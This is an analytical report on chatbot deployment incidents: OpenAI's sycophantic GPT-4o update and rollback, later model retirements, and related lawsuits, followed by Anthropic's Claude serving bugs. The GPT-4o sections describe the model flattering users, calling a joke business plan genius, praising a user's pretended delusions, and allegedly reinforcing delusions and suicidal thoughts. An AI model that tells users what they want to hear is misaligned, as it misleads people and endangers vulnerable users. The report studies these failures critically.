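Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear instead of giving accurate answers or good advice. ChatGPT described a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). When another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, the model praised their clarity and self-trust.

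OpenAI published a brief statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29 and a much longer account on May 2. Together they describe how the company built, tested and withdrew the update.

### Several changes in one model

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness. According to OpenAI, engineers develop each update by testing many small changes to the training process, often independently, and then combining them in a single new model. They start with a model that has finished the expensive early training and train it further on ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, a set of reward signals rates the answer, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

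Each reward signal measures something OpenAI wants, such as correctness, safety or how much users like an answer. The signals OpenAI chooses, and how much weight it gives each one, shape the model's behaviour.

The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since users may give one because the answer was right or because it flattered them.

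In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This can happen even if nobody alters the primary signal. OpenAI did not publish the real weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. The primary signal gives a candid answer three more points than a flattering one, and two changes to the training each add two points to flattering answers. The candid answer still leads by one point after either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by one after both, and training then makes flattery more likely each time the comparison comes up.

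Engineers cannot remove the effect of one reward signal from a trained model. To repair it, they would have to retrain the model without that signal and repeat the tests, while the previous weights were already available.

### What the checks before launch found

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers created many candidates for the April update and narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which some users receive a new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. Employees came to call the best performer HH.

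| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily |
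| Hands-on testing | Experts' impressions after extended use | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Sycophancy test | Not part of the launch process | None |

The safety tests could block a launch, but they mainly checked for harms other than flattering a well-meaning user. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (presenting false information as fact), but it used those tests more to track overall progress than to block a release. As a result, the expert testers were the only check that caught the problem.

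Accounts differ on how clearly OpenAI's staff identified the sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees described a more specific warning to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH off, and three employees said it had opened a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became a formal test result. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had less reason to be surprised by what followed.

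OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison agreed, writing in a commentary on the longer account that the biggest mistake seemed to be trusting automated tests and A/B results over the experts (Willison, 2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that sycophancy was already against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI had therefore defined this fault as a failure, but had no way to measure it.

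In OpenAI's defence, a feeling that a model is slightly off is a weak reason to withhold an update that users prefer. If any tester's unease could stop a release, few changes to a chatbot's personality would reach the public. But OpenAI could have looked for better evidence, since its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, agrees that the company should have had such a test, but also asks what it would have shown. His question is fair, because someone would still have to decide what score indicates too much sycophancy.

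### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. The update reached ChatGPT but not developers who used GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). Friday's entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists better choices about when to save memories, stronger problem-solving in technical subjects, and subtle changes to how the model responded, but not the new reward signal. OpenAI later admitted that the notes did not contain enough information.

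Users complained right away that the model praised them too much. OpenAI monitored early use, internal signals and feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that day that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", as quoted in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025).

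Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) uses copies of both versions that someone outside the company had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, initially attributed the fault to unintended effects of the old prompt, a plausible explanation that could have made the problem seem solved. OpenAI later confirmed that the line about matching the user's vibe did not cause the fault, and that the new wording was a temporary measure while it restored the old model.

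The system prompt edit made sense as a temporary measure because it changed only a few lines of text, needed no new weights, and was in place the same night that OpenAI recognised the problem. OpenAI says the edit reduced much of the harm. But the new instructions had to counteract behaviour that training had built into the weights. OpenAI later wrote that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's answers less than post-training does. VentureBeat reported that Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, also said after the rollback that prompts were too blunt for nuanced behaviour such as disagreeing gracefully.

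OpenAI began the full rollback on Monday, April 28. The next day, Altman posted that it was complete for free users and would hopefully be finished for paying users later that day. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces the post.

### Why it took a day to restore a saved model

The rollback took around 24 hours. OpenAI explained this only briefly, saying it needed the time to manage stability and avoid introducing new problems across the deployment. It did not mention any difficulty in finding the old weights or getting them to run. The previous version had left service only days before, so it was still fairly ready to redeploy.

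A phone can return to its old system in a few restarts, and a failed rollback affects only its owner. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a mistake during the rollback could have caused a much larger failure than the one OpenAI was trying to correct. The rollout of HH had also taken two days, so the return was not slow by OpenAI's standards. OpenAI completed the rollback for free users first, which is consistent with a gradual change, although it did not explain the order.

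Better detection could have saved far more time than a faster rollback. About five days passed between the start of the rollout and the end of the rollback, and for more than the first three, OpenAI changed nothing in response to the problem.

### The version that users got back

Without any new training, the rollback removed HH completely, which a prompt change could not have done. After the rollback, a CNN (2025) reporter asked ChatGPT whether she was a god. It discussed the question as a metaphor, then told her there was no evidence that any human was literally a deity. The answer is sensible, but one answer is not enough to tell how often the restored model flattered people.

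There is evidence that the restored version was still sycophantic. It dated from late March and was known internally as GG, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that it was one of the sycophantic versions Altman had meant by "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at maths, science and coding, so it restored its most recent earlier model, which was not necessarily the most recent one without the fault.

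Going back one more version might not have been enough either. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had already begun receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI released GG on March 27, so at least some of those conversations may have been with an earlier model.

This can happen with saved firmware versions too. If the health check cannot detect a certain fault, several versions in a row may contain it. The further back a company goes to avoid the fault, the more improvements it loses.

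The rollback did not restore the whole service to its earlier state. OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt, so users got the March weights with newer instructions. HH had changed when ChatGPT saved memories, but OpenAI does not explain in either account what happened to the memories saved while HH was running.

The harm from sycophancy also continued after HH was gone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that The New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. They did not attribute these cases to HH in particular, and they described ChatGPT agreeing with vulnerable users throughout the spring and summer. In August 2025, OpenAI made the less sycophantic GPT-5 the default in place of GPT-4o, but after users complained, it soon brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying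 customers.

### User approval as a health check

An AI company could try to copy Android's automatic rollback by restoring the old model whenever users rate the new one lower or use it less. In April 2025, this rule would have kept HH in service, because users in the A/B test preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day.

OpenAI's first account suggests why these measures were misleading. The company had focused on short-term feedback and not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records a reaction to one answer. A user may welcome the first compliment, but will learn that the praise means nothing if every message gets one.

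Thumbs ratings were both one of the new reward signals and one of the results OpenAI examined in the A/B test. A model trained to earn users' approval is likely to do well on a test of that approval, even if it has not become more useful. A health check has to measure something other than users' approval to catch a fault in the reward signals.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test group of 10,000 people would include about seven such users. Even if a new model harmed all seven, the average rating would hardly change, and some of them might give the model a thumbs-up.

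Automated monitoring can catch a bad update when the company knows what to count. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of its smaller o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. According to OpenAI's release notes, the update was meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. These flags do not depend on whether the user enjoyed the answer. The same monitoring might still have missed HH, because excessive praise for a bad business plan does not necessarily break a content rule.

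Public complaints led to HH's withdrawal after testing had failed to stop its release, partly because its flattery was so crude. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, argued that people were talking about GPT-4o only because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". A model that flattered its users more skilfully might have drawn fewer complaints and stayed in service longer.

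### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's most important promise was to formally consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to stopping a release on the basis of indirect measurements or experts' impressions, even when A/B test results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let interested users try updates early, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations.

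The clearest evidence of progress is in OpenAI's tests. By August 2025, OpenAI was scoring models for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages, where lower scores are better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of answers from early A/B tests of the fast model. Sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. An A/B test that counts flattering answers can give OpenAI grounds to reject a model that users like, which the April test could not do.

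These results need some caution because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. This probably helped reduce sycophancy, but it makes a good score on a similar test less convincing, for the same reason that thumbs ratings were weak evidence about HH.

Later in August, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after users complained that it was too formal. It announced the change publicly despite considering it subtle, and said internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*.

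OpenAI later tested for related problems. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new tests for emotional reliance and mental health in connection with an October 2025 update. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, OpenAI estimated how often the model would give disallowed answers in real use. It cautioned that these estimates were imperfect but said that earlier research had been able to predict whether the true rate would rise very significantly, which means a smaller increase could still go unnoticed.

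OpenAI's record on communication is mixed. A June 2025 note about ChatGPT's voice feature lists known limitations, including occasional drops in audio quality and unintended sounds resembling advertisements. But the notes for several 2026 updates to the default models describe improvements in tone and style and list no weaknesses in the new versions' behaviour. The notes up to August 2026 also don't mention any optional early trial of a new personality, although OpenAI could have run one without recording it there.

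A measured regression does not automatically block a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports statistically significant declines on two sets of deliberately difficult requests. The proportion of acceptable answers fell from 0.867 to 0.703 for gore and from 0.857 to 0.806 for sexual content. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying on a separate safeguard to keep graphic erotic content from users and on extra protections against both kinds of content for people it believed to be under 18.

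By September 2026, some tests of behaviour could stop a model before it reached the public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that Astra models had to pass before OpenAI's own staff could use them widely as coding agents. Later that month, OpenAI shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short in alignment tests. These decisions mainly concerned whether a powerful system would stay within its authority, so they do not establish that OpenAI would hold back a popular model for being too flattering.

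The commercial reasons to favour such a model remain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. HH had won its A/B test on measures that included whether users came back daily.

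## GPT-4o from 2025 to 2026: removed, restored and retired

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Many users wanted GPT-4o back, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying users. Six months later, OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again. In the meantime, some people preferred GPT-4o to its successor, while others claimed in lawsuits that it had caused deaths and delusions. The rollback of the sycophantic update in April 2025 had raised no such conflict, because few people defended the withdrawn version.

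### A launch without a transition

Users had no period in which to try both models, because the old ones disappeared from each account as soon as it received GPT-5 (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). If a user reopened an old conversation, ChatGPT continued it with the closest GPT-5 equivalent. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

OpenAI wanted to spare people a confusing menu of model names. Willison also disliked the menu, because many users had stayed on the default, GPT-4o, and missed a year of progress. OpenAI meant GPT-5's router to solve this by choosing a model for them.

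Users began complaining almost immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes some who had professional complaints, either because their way of working had broken or because they suspected that the router was sending their questions to cheaper models. Others felt a personal loss. In one Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression, and praised a warmth "that felt... human".

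OpenAI might have anticipated this. Platformer reported that about 200 people had gathered in San Francisco on August 2 to hold a funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3. Anthropic had given two months' notice before shutting off those models, so notice does not remove the sense of loss, though it gives people time to prepare.

Sam Altman promised on August 8 to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By August 12, it was in the menu for all paying users, who could also switch on several other old models. Altman conceded that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work "was a mistake".

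OpenAI restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT within five days. The company had never stopped running the model for developers, which presumably made it easier to reconnect ChatGPT to it.

### Why the return was not a rollback

OpenAI kept GPT-5 as the default and offered GPT-4o beside it, whereas a rollback would have replaced GPT-5 with GPT-4o. People on the free plan could not choose the old model. OpenAI also kept repairing the new service. It raised the limit on GPT-5's reasoning model to 3,000 messages a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025), and fixed faulty routing, according to Goldman's *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025).

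When users disagree about which model is better, offering both works better than a rollback. People who preferred GPT-5 kept it, and OpenAI could count how many chose GPT-4o. Altman said the company would watch usage to decide how long to support GPT-4o. Offering both versions would have worked badly for the April update, since the users most taken in by its flattery might have chosen to keep it.

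The router also makes the complaints harder to interpret. Many users thought GPT-5 was a single model, but they might have been comparing GPT-4o with any of several. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Goldman that he believed, but could not confirm, that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, whose answers contradicted each other. If he was right, some people who asked for GPT-4o had a problem that better routing could solve. GPT-4o was at least predictable, because they knew which model was answering.

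### Better on tests and worse for some users

Willison quoted a user who accepted that GPT-5 was designed to be stronger at reasoning and coding. The user relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, roleplay and emotional nuance, and found GPT-5 different enough to interfere with that work. Willison, who mostly used ChatGPT for research and programming, said he would not know how to test emotional nuance.

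Users may call a new model worse for different reasons, which can sound the same in a complaint but call for different responses. The model may fail at something the old one could do, which is a regression in the ordinary sense. Users may also have instructions that suited the old model and need rewriting, in which case the problem should fade as they adapt. Some users simply like the new model's manner less, a preference no test can disprove. Others may miss a behaviour that was bad for them, such as constant agreement.

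A new model can also be better on average and still draw a large number of such complaints. Platformer put ChatGPT's weekly audience at 700 million in August 2025. If a new model suited 95% of those users better and 5% worse, 35 million people would be worse off.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and the original GPT-5 models. It said it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models, and because they preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. It had since used their feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and added settings for warmth, enthusiasm and general tone. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

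That figure supports OpenAI's case, but OpenAI did not specify which users it had counted. If the total included people on the free plan, who could not select GPT-4o, the share among those who could was higher. Even 0.1% is a lot of people, since 0.1% of the weekly audience of August 2025 would be 700,000. Applying the percentage to daily users would give a smaller number, although ChatGPT had also grown since August.

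Low usage is also weak evidence that the remaining users had lost little. Most people will likely accept a default, and those who make the effort to pick an older model each day are probably the ones who value it most.

Altman had promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o, but the company gave 15 days. After the GPT-5 launch, Platformer had argued that people deserved at least several months' notice, except where a model risked catastrophic harm. OpenAI gave longer notice for two other models later in 2026, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI is tuning product behavior while pruning older model choices* (2026).

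| Model | Date of removal from ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | August 7, 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o, second removal | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | June 27, 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | August 26, 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | December 23, 2026 (planned) | 30 days |

### The same dispute over GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*). When GPT-6 followed, OpenAI seemed to have learned from the previous year. According to *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page from November, users who had specifically selected GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on it, and OpenAI did not retire any older model that users could select when GPT-6 arrived.

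On November 23, OpenAI began giving paying users a version of GPT-6.2 Sol that it had tuned for ordinary chat (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*). At the same time, it scheduled the removal of GPT-5.6 Sol for December 23, when that model will have been public for about five and a half months.

Users protested on X about losing a favourite model, according to *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (Qué!, 2026). Some called the replacement inferior, according to *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026).

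OpenAI's own tests point the other way. Banasiak (2026), in *ChatGPT dostaje nowy model. Dwa starsze idą w odstawkę*, gives three results:

| Test | GPT-6 | GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding images | 47.4% | 71.7% |
| Following especially complicated instructions | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web | 54.4% | 64.5% |

These are large gains over GPT-6, but the people who complained were comparing GPT-6.2 with GPT-5.6. None of the three tests measures tone or skill at conversation. Both OpenAI and the protesters could therefore be right. To find out, someone would have to compare GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 on the kinds of conversation the protesters had in mind.

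### The cost of an old model

Banasiak reports that OpenAI retired GPT-5.6 to free computing capacity for newer models, and that the company plans to routinely retire models that are two generations old.

Keeping an old model available is expensive. Its weights must stay loaded in the memory of specialised chips, which other models then cannot use. These chips work most efficiently when they process many requests together. A model with few users still needs a minimum number of machines, plus spares in case some fail, and much of that capacity may sit idle. Engineers also have to check every new feature and safety filter against each model that remains in the menu. Altman gave cost as the reason for limiting GPT-4.5 to the expensive Pro plan in August 2025, writing that "it costs a lot of GPUs".

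This argument only partly holds for GPT-4o. When OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT, it left developers' access unchanged, so it still had to keep the model running. The removal freed the machines that had served ChatGPT's users and ended the work of maintaining the model there, but it did not eliminate the model's whole cost.

The case for keeping an old model starts with what people who depend on it have built around it. A novelist may have spent months learning how to get a certain voice from GPT-4o, and a small business may have instructions that work with no other model. They were paying for a service that changed without their agreement, and better test scores don't make up for the work of starting again. In a video that Willison discusses, the academic Casey Fiesler argued that ChatGPT ought to be more careful when people ask it for personal advice, but that someone who already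 relies on it may suffer if that support disappears without warning.

OpenAI's best argument for retiring GPT-4o is that it cannot maintain every past version, and that it can carry a popular manner forward into a newer model. It attempted this with the warmth settings in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Phone makers likewise tend to repair a broken feature, such as a camera, in the next update, and an engineer can check that the repair works. With a newer model, only the users can judge whether it has recovered the manner they liked.

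### Harm attributed to GPT-4o

OpenAI knew of a problem with GPT-4o before it restored the model. In a post shortly before the GPT-5 launch, quoted by Willison, it acknowledged instances in which GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". On the weekend after the launch, The Wall Street Journal published an analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations posted online. According to Platformer, the analysis found dozens in which ChatGPT made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them. The conversations went back to May 2023 and were not a random sample, so the analysis could not show how common the problem was or how much of it GPT-4o caused.

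On August 26, 2025, two weeks after GPT-4o returned, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They argued in their complaint that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI published a post the same day about safeguards it hoped to improve.

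Seven more suits followed on November 6 on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints, according to a summary of an Associated Press story in 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*.

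Another case involves Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His mother's estate claims in a lawsuit that ChatGPT convinced him he was a warrior with a divine purpose. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to end a separate suit involving Soelberg's own estate.

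On February 3, 2026, a judge in San Francisco combined twelve cases for joint handling and paused them until a trial judge took over. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this procedural step, which involves no finding about the model. In their petition, the plaintiffs blame dependency on a lasting memory of intimate details, humanlike displays of empathy, heightened sycophancy, pressure to keep a conversation going and constant availability. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) also reports allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves.

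Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the dispute is over whether GPT-4o is a defective product. The court was still far from deciding this in August 2026, when the new judge was approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

The litigation has since widened. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, and cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that it set out to make users dependent. New private suits, including one that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced over the death of a 15-year-old, may join the coordinated cases. Not all of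 these later claims concern GPT-4o.

### Whether GPT-4o was a case for anti-rollback

One could argue that OpenAI should have refused to bring GPT-4o back, just as a phone with anti-rollback protection blocks old software with security flaws. The company had acknowledged a weakness in GPT-4o that mattered to vulnerable people, and GPT-5 had done better on OpenAI's tests for sycophancy.

But a phone manufacturer can fix a security flaw without taking away anything the owner values. In GPT-4o, the trait that users valued may also be the alleged defect. The Reddit user who mourned the model praised its humanlike warmth and understanding, and the plaintiffs list humanlike empathy among the features they say made it dangerous. With new training, OpenAI could perhaps remove the tendency to affirm delusions and keep the warm tone, but the result would no longer be the model that people had asked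 for.

Anti-rollback also relies on a fixed minimum version. OpenAI had no such minimum for GPT-4o, only scores that were better or worse. If it refused to offer any model that scored below the current one on some safety test, it could rarely roll back, because most new models improve on at least one. An update with a dangerous new fault might then have to stay in service. Android avoids this problem by raising the minimum only after the phone has accepted the new version. An AI company could likewise keep the old model available until its successor had been in wide use long enough for serious faults to appear.

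OpenAI did not present either retirement as a safety measure. It said it removed GPT-4o because of low usage and improvements in newer models, and GPT-5.6 because of capacity. It also left GPT-4o available to developers, who could build chat services with it, which would make little sense if the aim had been to take a dangerous model out of use. Retiring every model that is two generations old is not a safety measure either, since it would remove models because of their age, whether or not they were harmful.

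A provider should sometimes stop offering an old version even though some users prefer it. Preference is poor evidence of safety, since someone drawn into a delusion by a model may strongly prefer that model. The case for withdrawal depends on whether the old model causes serious harm and whether its replacement causes less. By August 2025, OpenAI had some evidence of both for GPT-4o, though not enough to tell how many people were at risk. That evidence would have justified bringing the model back with a fixed end date and extra protection for users in distress, but not removing it overnight, which could itself hurt people who had come to depend on it.

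Nobody has presented comparable evidence against GPT-5.6. If the only obstacle to keeping it available is the cost of running it, OpenAI could charge more to the people who want it, much as it reserved GPT-4.5 for its most expensive plan. A higher price would not have addressed the concern about GPT-4o, because the users most dependent on the model might also have been the most willing to pay.

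## Claude and Grok: worse behaviour with the same weights

In three incidents from 2025 and 2026, companies traced a chatbot's worse behaviour to parts of the service other than the model. Two involved Anthropic's Claude, and one involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Users often suspect a changed model when a chatbot gets worse, but restoring older weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would not have fixed these problems. The companies first had to find out which part was at fault, and Anthropic twice had to do so while several faults overlapped.

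### Claude in 2025: three faults in the serving system

In August and early September 2025, some users of Claude began to get poor or inconsistent answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company's own account of the incident, attributes them to three faults in the serving system:

| Fault | Start | Models | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Correction on September 4, in place everywhere by September 18 |
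| Corrupted output | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | August 28 for the Opus models; rollback on September 2 for Sonnet 4 |
| Wrong choice of the next word | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both) | Haiku 3.5, and probably some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rollback on September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

From August 5, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing to run the model with a context window of a million tokens. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, and a token is a word or part of a word. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, the process that spreads requests across machines, and many more requests went to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

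Misrouting a small share of requests can affect a large share of users. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Even at the initial rate of 0.8%, a person who sent 45 messages would have had about a 30% chance of this if each message had been routed independently (1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30). But the routing was "sticky", so after one request reached the wrong server, follow-up messages usually did too. One programmer could get a long run of bad answers while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing. Misrouting was much rarer for people who used Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

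Reversing only the August 29 load-balancing change would have removed most of the misrouting but left the original 0.8%. Anthropic corrected the routing rules instead.

The corrupted output came from a configuration error on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error gave high probabilities to tokens that should rarely appear, so an answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic rolled back the configuration change and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment checks.

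### How the likeliest word disappeared

The third fault was much harder to find. A model generates one token at a time. For each position, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. To avoid absurd choices, the software usually picks from only the most likely tokens, taking just enough of them for their combined probability to reach a threshold such as 0.99.

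Claude's software sometimes mistakenly omitted the most likely token when choosing the next one. Suppose a model has written "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95, "a" 0.02 and "located" 0.02. These invented numbers add up to 0.99, so the software chooses among the three and nearly always picks "Paris". If it omits "Paris", it picks one of the unlikely tokens instead.

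The problem involved two technical shortcuts. The weights of a large model are spread over tens of chips, which makes it slow to sort all the tokens by probability. Anthropic therefore used a faster method, approximate top-k, that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. The second shortcut was in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some steps to a 32-bit format that the chips handle faster. In the 16-bit format, 0.4000 and 0.4005 round to the same number, while in the 32-bit format 0.4005 remains larger. As a result, the most likely token could differ from one step to another.

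Anthropic had seen a symptom of this in December 2024, when the software occasionally dropped a token if the model was set to always choose the most likely one. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote this part of the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in approximate top-k, which sometimes gave completely wrong results, depending on the model's configuration and how many requests the chips were processing together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result.

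Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back that model's software as a precaution. Keeping an earlier version ready lets a company return to it before anyone understands what went wrong. But the earlier code presumably still contained the deeper fault, along with the workaround that hid it.

As a lasting fix, Anthropic switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens and did more of the calculation in 32-bit numbers. This made the service slightly less efficient. It could also change whether tokens near the threshold were eligible, and Anthropic told developers who had set their own threshold that they might want to adjust it. The repaired service therefore differed slightly from the one before August, although the weights were the same.

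### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests and performance measurements missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If the software picks "a" after "The capital of France is", the model can still write "a city called Paris", and a test that looks only for the right city will accept the answer. A wrong token in the middle of a computer program is more likely to do damage.

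The low rate also made the misrouting harder to detect. Even if every misrouted request had failed completely, a 0.8% share would have lowered an average score by less than one point. A test that sends its questions directly to a correctly configured server cannot detect a routing fault. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve the public.

Affected users' conversations could have helped engineers more, but Anthropic's privacy rules limited which ones they could read, especially when users had not submitted them as feedback. The complaints Anthropic received were contradictory because each fault had different symptoms and occurred at different rates on different platforms. Complaints increased sharply on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic had no established way to match them against recent infrastructure changes and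 did not immediately see the connection.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who criticised Anthropic because it seemed to have no unit tests for this code (small automated tests that each check one component) and planned to rely even more on evaluations of the whole model. He has a point, because a unit test could give the code a list of probabilities and check that it keeps the largest one, which is far more sensitive than asking Claude a question. But the fault came and went with the number of requests and the operations that ran before it, so a unit test might also have missed it unless it covered many combinations.

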